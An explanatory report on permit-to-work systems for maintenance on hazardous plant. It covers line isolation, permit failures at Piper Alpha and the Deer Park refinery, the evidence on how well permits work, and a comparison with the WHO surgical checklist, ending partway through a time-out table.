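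The limits of the task matter because the permit covers nothing outside them. In 1992 a fire at the Hickson and Welch chemical works in Castleford killed five people after workers began raking residue out of a still, a vessel for separating liquids by boiling. HSE uses the accident as a short case in HSG250 because the company had issued permits for the preparations but none for the raking. An auditor who read only the permits might have found nothing wrong. To find the gap, someone would have had to list every step of the job and check which permit covered it.

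### Isolating and clearing the line

How thoroughly to isolate V-204 depends on what is in the pipe and how much harm a leak could do. HSE's *The safe isolation of plant and equipment* (HSG253) includes a method for choosing a minimum standard of isolation. *Key aspects of HS(G) 253*, a set of slides by Hall, an HSE specialist inspector, works through several examples.

Hexane belongs in the second most dangerous of five substance categories. A pipe between 5 and 20 centimetres wide at less than 10 bar gets a low release factor, but the crowded pump bay gets a high location factor. Together they give a middling outcome, B, which for this category requires positive isolation, or complete separation from the rest of the plant. In an uncongested storage area with three to ten people at risk, the same pipe would get outcome C, and proved isolation, which relies on closed valves that operators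 have tested, would be enough. For liquefied petroleum gas, Hall concludes that a 75-millimetre pipe with a risk beyond the site needs positive isolation, and that a 25-millimetre pipe with only one or two people at risk needs proved isolation.

The operators start by closing two valves in a row on the tank side of V-204 and opening a small bleed valve between them, an arrangement called a double block and bleed. If the valve nearer the tank leaks, hexane can escape through the bleed instead of building up pressure behind the other valve. They do the same on the pump side. Then they open a joint on each side and insert a spade, a solid plate that blocks the pipe completely. Whoever inserts the spade has only the closed valves for protection, so they need to know that the valves hold.

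The operators prove the two valves on the tank side one at a time. They first close the valve nearer V-204, empty the section that the fitters will open and watch for rising pressure. If the pressure stays at zero, that valve is holding back the hexane. They then close the valve nearer the tank, empty the short space between the two valves and use the bleed to check for pressure there.

Henderson and colleagues saw several sites do this in a quicker order, closing and testing the valve nearer the live plant first and then closing the other. The valve nearer the fitters then has no pressure behind it, so nobody learns whether it would hold. Inspecting the valves later cannot show which order the operators used. A manager who wants both valves proved has to say so and allow time for it.

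The problem seems to be common. Brazier, a risk consultant, writes in *Degrees of Separation* that in his experience companies' isolation procedures often fall short, particularly in proving valves, although the requirements grew out of guidance the industry itself wrote in 1997. He also explains why the order of steps matters. Draining and venting need their own connections, which someone then has to isolate too, and a relief valve protecting the equipment from excess pressure should stay available for as long as possible.

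Another of HSG250's short cases concerns a permit that wrongly recorded a line as clear. Fitters cannot see into a steel pipe, so they rely heavily on this entry. "Line clear" is someone's conclusion without the evidence behind it. A better entry would be "Opened both drains at 07:20, flow stopped at 07:31, gas reading zero at both at 07:40, M. Reid". Even this does not prove the line is empty, because a blocked drain also stops flowing, so the fitters should loosen the first bolts as if the pipe still held hexane.

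### Checking the site, issuing and accepting

Before the shift supervisor issues the permit, the site checker walks along the pipe with the isolation certificate. On many forms, the checker then signs below a general statement that the isolation is correct. Henderson and colleagues point out that this signature could mean anything from having heard about the isolation to having inspected every valve. They prefer forms that state what the checker did. Some sites have the checker sign the tag on each valve or tear off part of it, which is hard to do without going to each valve.

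A person can check every valve and still miss one that is in the wrong position. Several companies told Henderson and colleagues about checks in which someone confirmed that each valve had its lock and tag but not whether it was open or closed. The locked valve at the Ciniza refinery would have passed such a check. The consultants also often saw position indicators that were hard to read or did not line up with the valve.

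Mistakes in the isolation plan are even harder to find on site. If the planner misreads the drawing and lists V-214 instead of V-241, the checker will find V-214 closed, locked and tagged, just as listed on the certificate. Henderson and colleagues therefore suggest a separate check of the plan for large or complicated isolations. This check has to use the drawing, because the certificate would contain any mistake in the plan.

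The supervisor signs the permit to confirm that the isolations and other precautions are in place, except those that can happen only during the work, such as the hourly gas tests. The lead fitter signs to accept the permit and to confirm that he has explained the job, its hazards and the precautions to the others.

Some companies also require the operators to take the fitters to the equipment and open a drain or vent in front of them. This is worth the few minutes it takes because it shows that the pipe is empty and that everyone means the same pipe. At one site that Henderson and colleagues describe, scaffolders put up a scaffold at the wrong equipment. Everyone after them assumed it marked the place to work, so they isolated, prepared and maintained the wrong item, although the paperwork named another. Nobody was hurt, because they had isolated the equipment they opened. In 2024, mechanics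 at the Deer Park refinery in Texas opened a pressurised pipe about five feet from the isolated one, causing a fatal release of hydrogen sulfide, as Baker reports in *'Completely preventable' labelling error caused fatal hydrogen sulfide release at Pemex refinery*.

HSG250 calls for a copy of the permit at or near the job and another in the main control room. The fitters can then check the limits of their task, and a control room operator who wants to start pump P-7 can see why it is out of service. Many sites also keep the keys to the valve padlocks in a lock box. Individual keys make it harder to remove an isolation by accident, but they can be a nuisance. Operators told Henderson and colleagues that they had laid out all the keys on the plant floor to find the right one. For some jobs a simple cable lock may be enough to warn people, and staff are less likely to work around it.

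### Stopping, changing shift and sharing an isolation

At 14:30, after removing the old valve, the fitters discover that the new gaskets are the wrong size. The right ones will arrive in the morning. The fitters close both open ends of the pipe with blank plates, and the supervisor suspends the permit. A general alarm or a conflict with another job would also be a reason to suspend it.

HSE treats a suspended permit as live until someone cancels it. No one is working on the pipe, but V-204 is missing, the spades are in place and the pump has no supply. An operator who thought the permit was finished might remove the locks and try to start the pump. The night shift on the Piper Alpha oil platform started a pump in 1988 without knowing that its safety valve was missing. The suspension entry should describe the state of the plant and what operators must not do as a result, for example "V-204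 removed, both ends blanked, spades in place. Do not start P-7."

Some software uses "live" more narrowly than HSG250 does. In Groupe Euris' *Suspend a Permit (Revalidation)*, part of a manual for electronic permits, a permit is "live" while people may work under it and becomes "suspended" when work stops. In HSG250, a permit is also live if the plant is still in an abnormal state under it. A site that uses both should make sure nobody reads "suspended" as "safe to restart".

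The day supervisor explains the suspended job to the night supervisor at the shift change, ideally with the permit in front of them. If the fitters were working through the change, the incoming supervisor and lead fitter would have to check that the plant was still safe and sign for a new expiry time. HSE asks for clear instructions to the next shift whenever a job is unfinished. The people who take over did not see the valves being closed or tested, so they depend on the record and should look at the isolation themselves.

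In the morning, somebody has to confirm that the permit's conditions still hold. Groupe Euris' *Re-issue (Revalidate) a Permit* calls for a check of the site, the precautions and any attached certificates. One person then re-issues the permit and the performing authority accepts it again. Without this step, the fitters would be relying on the previous day's gas reading and inspection.

#### Permits that depend on each other

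Two jobs that are safe separately can be dangerous together. For example, welding a handrail above a pump bay is safe while the hexane line is closed and full, but not while the line is open for valve work. The valve and welding permits have to name each other, because the welder will probably read only his own. Control room staff also have to know about both jobs, in case one finishes early or runs late.

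A shared isolation is easier to overlook. Suppose a technician is replacing a pressure gauge on the same stretch of pipe under permit 622, relying on the same closed valves as the fitters. If the fitters finish first and hand back their permit, the operators have what looks like a good reason to open the valves while he is still working on the open connection. HSG250 includes a short case in which someone opened a valve while a second fitter was still working.

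The remedy is an isolation certificate that lists every permit relying on the isolation, so that operators remove the isolation only after the last of those jobs is complete. Software can enforce this. According to IBM's *Isolation certificates*, the documentation for one such program, nobody can remove an isolation until work on all related permits and certificates is complete, and users can list the permits and certificates that share it. But the list includes only the links that somebody has entered, so the technician's permit will be missing if it does not mention the valves.

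### Handing back the line and cancelling the permit

Once the new valve is in place, the lead fitter signs that the work is complete. The shift supervisor signs to confirm this and take back control of the line, which is then ready for testing but not yet for use. Webb (2022), in *Safe plant reinstatement following intrusive work; new Energy Institute guidance*, says this confirmation should always include a visit to the work site. Webb drafted the guidance for the Energy Institute, a professional body, after HSE became concerned about leaks when companies put equipment back into service.

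The request was to replace one valve, but the work has disturbed six places that could leak: two new joints at V-204, two joints that the operators opened for the spades, and a bleed on each side. A bleed caused one of the accidents that Webb describes, a release of 97 kilograms of gas from an offshore platform. Staff had used it to prove an isolation before removing a safety valve. They left it open behind a blank flange that nobody had fully tightened, and neither the permit nor the work pack mentioned it. The company's register of disturbed joints listed the safety valve's joints but not the blank.

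To test the joints at V-204, the operators fill the section between the spades with nitrogen, typically to 90 or 95 percent of the pressure at which the relief valve opens. They brush soap solution on the joints and look for bubbles. If a joint leaks, tightening its bolts may only hide the fault until the line is in use, so Webb wants someone to find the cause. The two spade joints need a separate test after the operators remove the spades. Positive isolation protects the fitters better than closed valves do, but it leaves more joints to reseal.

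The operators then remove the remaining isolations in the order they planned before the job. They walk the line again to confirm that every valve is in its normal position and any alarms or automatic shutdowns they disabled are working. Once the line is back in service, the supervisor cancels the permit. Hand-back, when the fitters vouch for their repair, is separate from cancellation because only operations can vouch for the whole line.

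Henderson and colleagues often found that companies put less care into this stage than into the preparations. They explain that everybody concentrates on preparing the job because a mistake there can injure the person who opens the pipe, although a mistake in putting the plant back together may cause a much larger accident. One company had well-designed forms for testing its automatic shutdowns, but the forms had no space to record that someone had switched the shutdown back on.

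Figures from the British offshore industry support the concern. Operators reported 5,187 unintended releases of oil and gas between October 1992 and the end of 2020, and 811 of them (15.6 percent) involved reinstatement or start-up. In the last five years of that period, the share was 7.2 percent (38 of 531), and the number fell to fewer than 8 a year, from about 33 a year before 2016. Webb thinks things might be improving, but considers these activities particularly risky because they take up little of an installation's life. The figures do not include how often operators put equipment back into service, so less maintenance may explain part of the fall.

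### Electronic permits

Many sites still manage permits on paper. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells permit software, calls permits to work the least digitalised process in health, safety and environmental management. It also suggests linking permits to records of past accidents, so that supervisors can see what went wrong on similar jobs when they write a permit.

*ISMS-CR* (2026) describes a system for an Indian railway workshop that automatically checks for expired, duplicate and overlapping permits. The person who accepts a permit still has to review the job site, and a safety officer can suspend or revoke it. Henderson and colleagues add that printed isolation certificates avoid copying errors, and that some systems will not print a permit until more than one person has contributed to it. This makes it harder for one person to complete a permit alone, though colleagues can get around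 the restriction by sharing passwords.

It is less clear how much safer the work becomes. The ISMS-CR paper explains how the system works, which is not evidence that it prevents accidents. *Integrated Digital Management System for Railway Workshops* (2026) argues for a similar system by noting that manual processes delay approvals and leave documents incomplete, which software could well improve. It also cites injury figures, with cuts at 28.7 percent and abrasions at 21 percent, but these are weaker support for electronic permits because many such injuries probably happen during ordinary work that needs no permit.

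An Indonesian company makes larger claims for its PKT e-Permit, in a summary filed under the unrelated conference title *Shift Work Fatigue Risk Evaluation, a Review and Case Study*. It reports that the system cut the time spent issuing and compiling permits by up to 80 percent and paper use by over 66 percent. Whether saving that time is an improvement depends on how people used it before. If a permit took 50 minutes, including 30 spent inspecting the pump bay, an 80 percent cut would leave 10 minutes, too few for the same inspection. A company that introduces such a system should time the site visit separately from the paperwork.

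In its 2005 guidance, HSG250, HSE advises that an electronic system should not allow anyone to issue a permit remotely without a site visit, or to alter one without telling everybody concerned. An electronic signature identifies the account that approved the permit, but does not show whether the account's owner looked at the valve. Requiring the checker to scan a code on each valve's tag would provide better evidence of a visit, but the checker would still have to see whether the valve was closed.

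Switching from paper to electronic permits carries its own risks, which HSE tells companies to assess beforehand. HSE also wants staff trained in the permit process as well as the software, because someone who knows only the software can fill in the whole permit but name the wrong valve. HSG250 also calls for printed copies at the job and a back-up for power or software failures, which may happen while pipes are open and valves are locked.

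## Where permits to work have failed

On the evening of 6 July 1988, two permits were open for the same pump on Piper Alpha, an oil platform about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. One was for a repair to the pump and the other was for work on its relief valve, which fitters had already removed. The night shift knew that the repair had not started, but did not know that the valve was missing. When the platform's other pump of the same kind stopped, they apparently tried to put this one back into service.

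The explosions and fires that followed killed 165 of the 226 people on board and two members of a rescue crew. A public inquiry led by Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, sat for 180 days and concluded that the most likely cause was a leak where the valve had been.

### Two permits for one pump

Pumps A and B injected condensate, a liquid that is mostly propane, into the platform's oil pipeline. As Macleod and Richardson explain in *Piper Alpha* (2018), one pump ran while the other stood by, so fitters could work on pump A without stopping production. They removed its relief valve and almost certainly closed the open pipe with a blank flange, a solid metal cover. Nobody tested the flange for leaks, and the inquiry believed the fitters had not fully tightened it.

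The valve was not back in place by the end of the day shift. According to CCPS's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), an American engineering body's summary of the inquiry, staff decided to finish the job the next day instead of working overtime. The maintenance supervisor suspended the permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operators how far the work had got.

The night operators could still have learned about the valve in several ways. The two accounts together explain why none of them worked.

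| Possible source | Why it did not help |
|---|---|
| Shift handover | Staff discussed the pump repair but not the valve |
| Control room and maintenance logs | Nobody had made an entry about the valve |
| Permit for the pump repair | It had no reference to the valve permit |
| File of suspended permits | It was in the safety office, sorted by trade instead of location |
| A look at the pump | The valve's place was one floor up, about 15 metres away |
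| Locks on the pump's inlet and outlet valves | There were none |

Pump B stopped at about 21:45 and would not restart. Macleod and Richardson think it was reasonable, given what the operators knew, to consider using pump A. The operators only had to reconnect its electricity and open two valves from a panel beside it. The platform exploded at about 22:00. The inquiry thought that as little as 30 kilograms of condensate, escaping over half a minute, could have caused this first explosion. The fire then burst the large gas pipelines that connected Piper Alpha to other platforms, and the burning gas from them destroyed it.

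The accounts differ on where the valve permit was that night. CCPS considers it likely that one permit was in the control room and the other in the safety office, while Macleod and Richardson have the suspended permits in the safety office. Even if it was in the safety office, an operator who looked up the pump repair could have missed it, because a different trade might have been doing the valve work. There were also many permits to search. HSE's guidance, HSG250, gives a figure of 124 outstanding permits in "February 1998", which is a misprint for 1988, because the platform had been on the seabed since 1989.

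It may have been safe to issue both permits, because pump A was out of use. The danger arose hours later, when people who had not issued either permit wanted to put the pump back into service. A cross-reference between the permits would have helped if the operators had reread the pump permit before starting the pump, but they may have felt no need to, because they remembered what it was for. A padlock on the inlet valve would have made them look for whoever had the key. Piper Alpha had no such padlock, and it also lacked the spades and double valves that HSE now recommends for dangerous substances.

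### Why managers thought the permits were working

Occidental, which operated Piper Alpha, had a written procedure that might have prevented the misunderstanding. Maintenance and operations staff were supposed to meet, inspect the work site and sign off each permit together. But the fitters finished work when the operators were busy with their own shift change. The fitters got into the habit of signing the permits and leaving them in the control room or safety office, and the lead production operators did not review the suspended permits at handover.

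Other parts of the procedure had lapsed too. Signatures and gas test results were often missing, and operators often suspended or closed permits without inspecting the site. CCPS quotes the finding that staff "knowingly and flagrantly disregarded" the procedure. The inquiry concluded that the procedure was inadequate, that people did not follow it, that they did not have enough training and that no one monitored it.

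Occidental's lead safety operator was responsible for monitoring and reported no problems, and the managers did not check for themselves. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) repeated the inquiry report's criticism that the company had taken a lack of feedback as a sign that all was well. A manager who read a few dozen used permits would probably have noticed the missing signatures.

There had also been warnings. In September 1987 an accident on the platform killed a rigger and exposed faults in both the permits and the shift handovers. The company pleaded guilty in the resulting court case but did not substantially improve the permit system. Earlier in 1988, a senior maintenance technician had raised concerns about permits at a meeting at company headquarters.

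The explanation of the first explosion is an inference, since most of the physical evidence sank and none of the platform's senior managers survived. The evidence about the permits is stronger, because it comes from many witnesses who had used them. Even if the first leak came from somewhere else, the platform's permit system allowed operators to start a pump without knowing that part of it was missing.

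### The wrong flange at Deer Park

In October 2024, a crew with a valid permit opened the wrong pipe at the Deer Park refinery in Texas, which belongs to PEMEX, the Mexican state oil company. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB)'s final report, *Fatal Hydrogen Sulfide Release at PEMEX Deer Park Refinery* (2026), traces the job over three days. The crew was working in the refinery's Amine Unit, which separates out hydrogen sulfide, a highly toxic gas. The unit has two identical parts, ARU6 and ARU7. Operators had shut down, emptied and isolated ARU6 for maintenance, but ARU7 was still running. At one platform, unlabelled pipes from the two parts were five feet apart.

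On the night of 8 October, workers from the contractor Repcon installed 15 blinds, which do the same job as spades, in ARU6. At 8:18 a.m. on 10 October, after the maintenance was finished, a PEMEX operator issued Repcon's day crew a permit to remove all 15. He walked round the unit with them and showed that the pipes at 13 of the blinds were empty. He did not show this for the other two, which were on pipes for acid gas (mostly hydrogen sulfide), because he expected to be present when the crew opened them.

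The operator watched the crew deal with 12 blinds and then left for other duties. At about 3:30 p.m. he briefed his replacement and went home. By then the crew had finished the first 13, and two workers climbed to the platform to remove number 407, one of the two blinds in the acid gas pipes. They started unbolting a flange on ARU7 instead.

Both men were breathing air from a hose and had taken off their personal gas detectors, as the refinery's rules allowed, so they could not smell or measure the gas when it began to leak. Detectors about 100 feet away registered it. The technicians in charge of them tried to radio the refinery's operators, but later told the CSB that nobody had answered. A minute later, at 4:23 p.m., the flange burst open. One of the two men died near the ladder from the platform. The gas also killed a man from another contractor who was working about 250 feet downwind,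 and 13 other workers went to medical facilities. About 12 tonnes of hydrogen sulfide escaped before emergency crews closed the flange almost an hour later.

#### How the crew chose the flange

The operator had given the foreman a list of the blinds and a sketch of the pipes. The sketch showed Blind 407 on a piece of pipe that did not connect to anything. It also showed 407 next to Blind 408, which was really several yards away and reached from a different platform. Operators had hung tags on the other 14 blinds to help the contractors, but 407 was hard to reach, so they tied its tag to a railing above, where the two men did not see it.

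The men removing Blind 407 were mainly looking for a red locking device. For at least ten days they had worked in the neighbouring Sulfur Unit, which PEMEX had shut down completely for maintenance. Crews there put these devices over the bolts of each flange with a blind in it. PEMEX had not asked for them in the Amine Unit, but the night crew had fitted them anyway out of habit. The men saw an unlocked device on the ARU7 flange and took it for the sign they wanted.

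The correct flange did have a mark, a cross inside a circle. An operator, a maintenance worker and the person opening the pipe each draw one part of this mark to show that all three have agreed on the place. But nobody was required to erase it after the job, and one operator complained to the CSB that all the flanges already had such marks.

The men could also have seen from the position of the ARU7 blind that the pipe was open. One of them later read the positions correctly from photographs, but he told investigators that he had not been checking the position because he was looking for locking devices. PEMEX had told the foreman that part of the Amine Unit was running but had not told the crew directly. The crew thought the unit was shut down like the Sulfur Unit, so they had little reason to check whether the pipe was empty.

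#### An instruction with two meanings

The permit included the note "Ops present for each break", which was meant to ensure that an operator was there whenever someone opened a pipe to the air. The operator said he had also told the foreman to alert someone before opening the acid gas pipes. The foreman thought the requirement applied only to the first break that morning, and that the operators had given him permission to continue.

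The CSB's summary says that the crew overlooked the instruction, but the interviews suggest that the foreman knew about it and understood it differently. Larger letters would help a reader who missed the instruction but not one who misunderstood it. The note also left out who should fetch the operator and what to do if nobody came. Before the crew reached Blind 407, they had already kept working after the operator left, apparently without anyone objecting.

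PEMEX's rules allowed several jobs on one permit only if they had the same hazards and safeguards. This permit required simple filter respirators for 13 of the blinds and a separate air supply for the other two, so anyone comparing the entries could have seen that it broke the rule. The CSB believes that a separate permit for the acid gas pipes, issued just before that work, would have led to another inspection and probably prevented the accident.

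This is plausible, because a crew without a permit has to ask for one, whereas this crew only had to remember a note. But it depends on the timing, since an operator in a hurry could have signed both permits at 8:18 a.m. and left in the same way.

The permit also had a ticked box to confirm that someone had reviewed conflicting work nearby. The rules required a separate form for this review, but nobody had filled one in. An operator told the CSB, "That box probably gets checked a lot without people even thinking about it". PEMEX's procedure for the Amine Unit warned that gas from a large leak might drift into neighbouring units. A proper review would not have stopped the men from choosing the wrong flange, but it might have saved the worker downwind. PEMEX could, for example, have postponed the job until fewer people were in the Sulfur Unit.

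As at Piper Alpha, there was a system for finding such problems. After discovering that completed permits did not match its procedures, PEMEX had set up audits of them. But it did not carry out the audits as planned, and operators went on issuing permits without feedback from their supervisors. Several operators had also worried about moving crews from an empty unit to a running one.

### Two similar accidents in 2025

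The CSB describes two more cases in which contractors opened the wrong equipment. In one, in February 2025, workers at a refinery in Martinez, California, were supposed to install a blind at a flange that operators had marked with a yellow tag. Nobody had trained the workers in the refinery's tagging system. They opened a different flange instead, and the resulting fire lasted three days.

In May 2025, an operator at the Olin chemical plant in Freeport, Texas, issued a permit to replace a rupture disc, a plate that bursts to relieve excess pressure. The permit named the correct disc, but operators had mistakenly emptied and tagged the pipe around an identical one nearby. The workers followed the permit and opened a pipe full of liquid chlorine, releasing about 8,000 pounds.

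At Deer Park, the operators had isolated the equipment named on the permit, but the crew went to the wrong place. The Olin crew went to the place named on the permit, where they were unprotected because the operators had isolated the wrong equipment. Comparing the permit with the isolation would have caught only the Olin mistake. To catch both, someone has to check that the permit, the isolation and the place where the crew is about to work all match, preferably just before the crew loosens the first bolt. The operator and crew at Olin did not visit the equipment together beforehand. An operator did go round with the Deer Park crew, but hours before they reached Blind 407.

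### Marking pipes and marking patients

The CSB found no industry standard for marking exactly where a crew should open a pipe. It asked the American Society of Mechanical Engineers to write guidelines, and pointed to surgery as a field that already has such marks. It compared the tags, locking devices and crosses at Deer Park to surgical teams marking patients in inconsistent ways. The surgical solution is to use one type of mark, such as the surgeon's initials, as close as possible to the incision.

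To support this, the CSB cites a 2014 study by a research trust and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. Participating organisations that adopted the study's tools reduced the number of cases with identifiable risks of wrong-site surgery by 46 percent in scheduling, 63 percent in the area where patients wait before surgery and 51 percent in the operating room. The CSB concludes that marking standards in medicine and the utilities have made misidentification rarer.

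The figures count cases in which something, such as an inconsistent mark, could have led to a wrong-site operation, rather than the operations themselves. The tools also included measures other than marking, such as better briefings, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the marks.

Even a count of wrong-site operations would be hard to interpret. Hospitals voluntarily reported 463 wrong-patient, wrong-site, wrong-side and wrong-procedure cases to the Joint Commission from 2010 to 2013. The study's upper estimate of the true number was 50 a week, or about 10,400 over those four years. If that is right, hospitals reported fewer than one in 20.

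The CSB's other example is the American telephone service that arranges for utilities to mark buried pipes and cables before someone digs. It reports that people who call first have a 99 percent chance of avoiding an accident. It is hard to tell how much the marks help without the same figure for people who dig without calling.

PEMEX's rules for cutting pipes are a better argument for marking. Before a cut, the people doing the work put orange tape on the exact spot, and both they and an operator sign it there. This rule did not cover opening flanges. If the two men had needed an operator's signature on the flange in front of them, they would have had to bring an operator to it. The signature also makes the mark specific to one job, unlike the crosses at Deer Park. But a mark does not help people who fail to look for it. The California surgeon who operated on the wrong knee had initialed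 the correct one.

### Permits on ordinary days

Accident reports describe permits at their worst. *A Survey of Permit-to-Work Systems and Forms* (Riley and Weyman, 1995) examined how companies normally used them. Riley and Weyman visited 19 British chemical companies, each with fewer than 250 staff, and held 50 interviews with fitters who worked under permits, supervisors who issued them and managers who ran the system. The survey followed a 1987 HSE report that linked 30 percent of reported incidents in the chemical industry to maintenance. Missing or inadequate permit systems played a part in about a fifth of those, or 6 percent of all reported incidents.

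Nearly all the permit forms had spaces for the work, the equipment and the precautions, but only 20 percent, or about four of the 19 companies, had one for identifying hazards. The supervisor often identified hazards in his head. Half the companies had copied their system, often from a parent company. Some completed permits gave a vague location, such as "east side of building B", or described the job only as "maintenance work". In 70 percent of responses, the permit did not deal with overlapping jobs, the problem that proved fatal on Piper Alpha.

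The interviewers asked fitters what they would do if the job turned out to differ from the one on the permit. Fifty-three percent said they would check with their supervisor, but 35 percent said they would probably carry on and do what was needed. Few managers or supervisors expected this. Managers and supervisors could read a permit as the limit of the job while the fitter holding it took it as permission to get the equipment working.

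The 35 percent is a rough figure. Riley and Weyman do not say how many of the 50 people were fitters, but 35 and 53 percent would fit six and nine out of 17. With so few people, the true share among fitters at similar companies could easily be anywhere from 15 to 60 percent. Some of those interviewed may also have been reluctant to tell an interviewer from a government laboratory that they would carry on.

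Delay was the most common complaint, mentioned by 40 percent. The person who could authorise a permit was often hard to find, and some permits were "catching up" with work that had already begun. That work started without a review, although its permit might look the same as any other in the file. The usual monitoring, a yearly check of whether people had completed their permits properly, would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

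Five companies had made the delay worse by requiring a permit for every job, including changing light bulbs. Riley and Weyman warn that staff then come to see permits as an obstacle. They also found supervisors who wrote "gloves and goggles" on every permit, or asked for more protection than the job needed, in some cases perhaps to avoid blame if something went wrong. Some fitters disliked signing for precautions because they worried about being held responsible later.

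Of the 50 people, 17 (34 percent) had received no training in permits, although 92 percent of respondents thought this training was important. Permit forms at 17 of the 19 companies included a hand-back procedure, but staff often ignored it, and some fitters went home with the permit still in their pocket.

The survey is more than 30 years old and covers small and medium-sized companies, so its percentages are weak evidence about a large refinery today. The problems it found still occur, though. At Deer Park, the instructions were vague, a foreman and an operator disagreed about what the permit allowed, and people ticked a box out of habit. *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants*, a study of accidents in South Korea from 2010 to 2017, reports many cases in which people did hazardous work without a risk assessment or a permit. Yet it counts only two deliberate violations of safety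 laws and regulations, and seems to treat most of the missing permits as lapses. The split between lapses and violations is uncertain, because accident reports often don't show whether someone forgot a permit or decided to work without one.

### Estimating how often people make mistakes

In *Human Error Analysis in a Permit to Work System*, Jahangiri, Hoboubi and colleagues (2015) studied one chemical plant in Iran, where four people handled the permits: a shift supervisor, a safety officer and two "site men" who prepared the equipment. The researchers interviewed and watched them, divided the process into 11 main tasks and estimated the probability of an error in each. The estimates averaged 11.2 percent, and the highest, for flammable gas testing, was 50.7 percent.

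The researchers estimated this figure using SPAR-H, a method that the US nuclear regulator developed for power stations, rather than by counting wrong gas tests. SPAR-H starts with an error probability of 0.001 for a simple action, or 0.01 for a task that requires a diagnosis. The analyst multiplies this by factors for eight conditions, such as stress, training and the quality of the written procedure. One of the site men had only six months' experience, which gave a factor of 3, and the procedure for gas testing was poor, which gave a factor of 5. His probability of error was therefore 0.001 × 3 × 5 = 0.015, or 1.5 percent.

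The estimate rises from 1.5 to 50.7 percent because of an adjustment for dependency, the chance that one mistake leads to another. The site men isolated the equipment and then tested it for gas themselves, so someone who had isolated the wrong pipe might also test the wrong pipe. The researchers rated this dependency as high, so SPAR-H adds 1 to the probability and divides by 2, which gives (1 + 0.015) ÷ 2, or about 0.507. The result can never be less than 0.5, even if the tester is excellent. The second site man had more experience, and the estimate for him was still 50.2 percent.

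These two figures for gas testing also raise the study's average from 6.9 to 11.2 percent. They make up 45 percent of the sum of its 20 estimates, which include one for each site man on some tasks. An earlier study by some of the same researchers used a different method and produced estimates from 4.4 to 38.3 percent. Gas testing had the highest estimate there too, so the ranking may be more reliable than the numbers.

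The estimate therefore does not show that half of all gas tests are wrong. The more useful finding is the researchers' estimate that having a qualified person other than the site men do the test, with a suitable procedure, would reduce the probability of error to about 5 or 6 percent. The size of this reduction also comes from the formula, but Henderson and colleagues made the same recommendation for checking isolations after watching how such mistakes happen.

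### Judging permits by their failures

Investigations begin after something has gone badly wrong, so the permits that investigators see are mostly ones that failed. Suppose a plant issues 10,000 permits a year, and 100 of those jobs start out with a dangerous fault. The permit checks stop 95 of them, and the other five cause accidents. A second plant also issues 10,000 permits but has only five dangerous faults. Its checks stop none of them, and all five cause accidents. Investigators would find five accidents and five failed permits at each plant, even though the first plant's checks prevented 95 accidents.

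The 95 successes would leave little trace. If an operator notices the wrong valve number and corrects it before signing, the permit looks like any other, and few people would report the correction as an incident. HSE's finding that permits played a part in a fifth of maintenance incidents has the same limitation. It shows that permits often fail to prevent accidents, but not how many more there would be without them.

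Investigators also know that the crew opened the ARU7 pipe, which makes the tag on the railing and the ambiguous note stand out. Many jobs at Deer Park may have had equally poor tags and notes and ended safely. The CSB can show how these faults contributed to this accident, but it cannot tell from one accident how much they raise the risk in general.

Audits are a partial remedy because they can include sites that have not had an explosion. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Independent Assessment of Work Planning and Control at the Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2026) covers a visit to an oil storage site in Louisiana between July and September 2025. Contra Costa Health's *Safety Audit Summary* covers the county's audit of the Martinez refinery in the winter of 2024, which examined maintenance and contractor safety, among other subjects. An auditor can establish how often people follow the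 procedure, but it is much harder to tell whether following it prevents accidents, because sites that follow it carefully probably also have better equipment and more experienced staff.

The best evidence would come from comparing similar jobs with and without permits, but none of these studies did that. Such a comparison would be very difficult, because serious accidents are rare and no responsible company would open toxic pipes without a permit for an experiment. If permits cut the risk of a serious leak from one in 10,000 jobs to one in 20,000, a trial would need about 470,000 jobs in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A site that issues 20 permits a day would take 64 years to reach that number.

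Comparing two kinds of permit would be much easier. A company could have half its sites issue a separate permit for each toxic pipe while the other half continued to combine jobs. An observer would go to the equipment just before the crew loosened the first bolt, record whether they were at the wrong place, and could stop the job if they were. Such mistakes are almost certainly far more common than deaths.

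## Running a surgical time-out, and whether patients do better

Surgical researchers have many times compared operations done with and without the WHO checklist, because hospitals that adopted it had records of their earlier operations. The studies of permits made no such comparison between similar jobs. One checklist study covers more than 200,000 operations. Surgeons still disagree about how many lives the checklist saves, and some doubt that anyone has shown it saves any.

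### The three pauses

According to *Checking In on the Checklist*, a report by two organisations that promote WHO's surgical checklist, WHO's experts wanted a remedy that was simple, measurable and usable anywhere. They had not planned to write a checklist and at first expected to choose one or two measures. They ended up with 19 items on a single page, which a team works through in three pauses.

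| Pause | When | Who takes part | What they confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Before the anaesthetic | Nurse and anaesthetist, ideally also the surgeon | Identity, procedure, site and consent; the mark on the site; anaesthetic equipment and drugs; the oxygen monitor; allergies; breathing problems; risk of heavy bleeding |
| Time-out | Before the first incision | Everyone in the room | Names and roles; patient, procedure and site; antibiotics; expected problems; scans |
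| Sign-out | Before the patient leaves the room | Nurse, anaesthetist and surgeon | The operation performed; counts of sponges, needles and instruments; specimen labels; equipment faults; concerns about recovery |

Patients are usually awake at the sign-in, so they can still correct the team. The sign-out comes too late to prevent a wrong operation and is more like handing back a permit. If the sponge count is short, for example, the team searches the drapes, the rubbish and the wound, and may take an X-ray.

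WHO (2009) says in its implementation manual that each pause should take no more than a minute. The team goes through the items aloud, because the checklist is likely to be far less effective if someone just fills it in as a form. The checklist coordinator, often a nurse, may irritate colleagues by holding the team back, so WHO advises hospitals to choose this person carefully. A Canadian guide, *Detailed Explanation of the Surgical Safety Checklist Items* (2009), suggests that the surgeon may be in the best position to coordinate the checklist. A surgeon will probably find it easier to get everyone's attention, but is also the person waiting to start the operation.

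### The time-out, item by item

In this invented example, a team is about to remove a woman's left kidney because of a tumour when the circulating nurse asks everyone to stop.

| Item | Who answers | What it could bring to light |
|---|---|---|
| Names and roles | Everyone | Nobody knows the trainee who is about to assist |
| Patient, procedure and site | Surgeon, anaesthetist and nurse, each separately | The patient is lying in position for an operation on the right kidney |
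| Antibiotic within the last 60 minutes | Usually the anaesthetist | The patient had her dose 80 minutes ago, before a delay |
| Critical steps, duration and expected blood loss | Surgeon | The tumour is close to a large vein, so she could lose two litres of blood |
| Concerns about the patient | Anaesthetist | Her heart disease makes heavy bleeding more dangerous |
| Sterility and equipment | Nurse | The clamps for the vein are not in the room |
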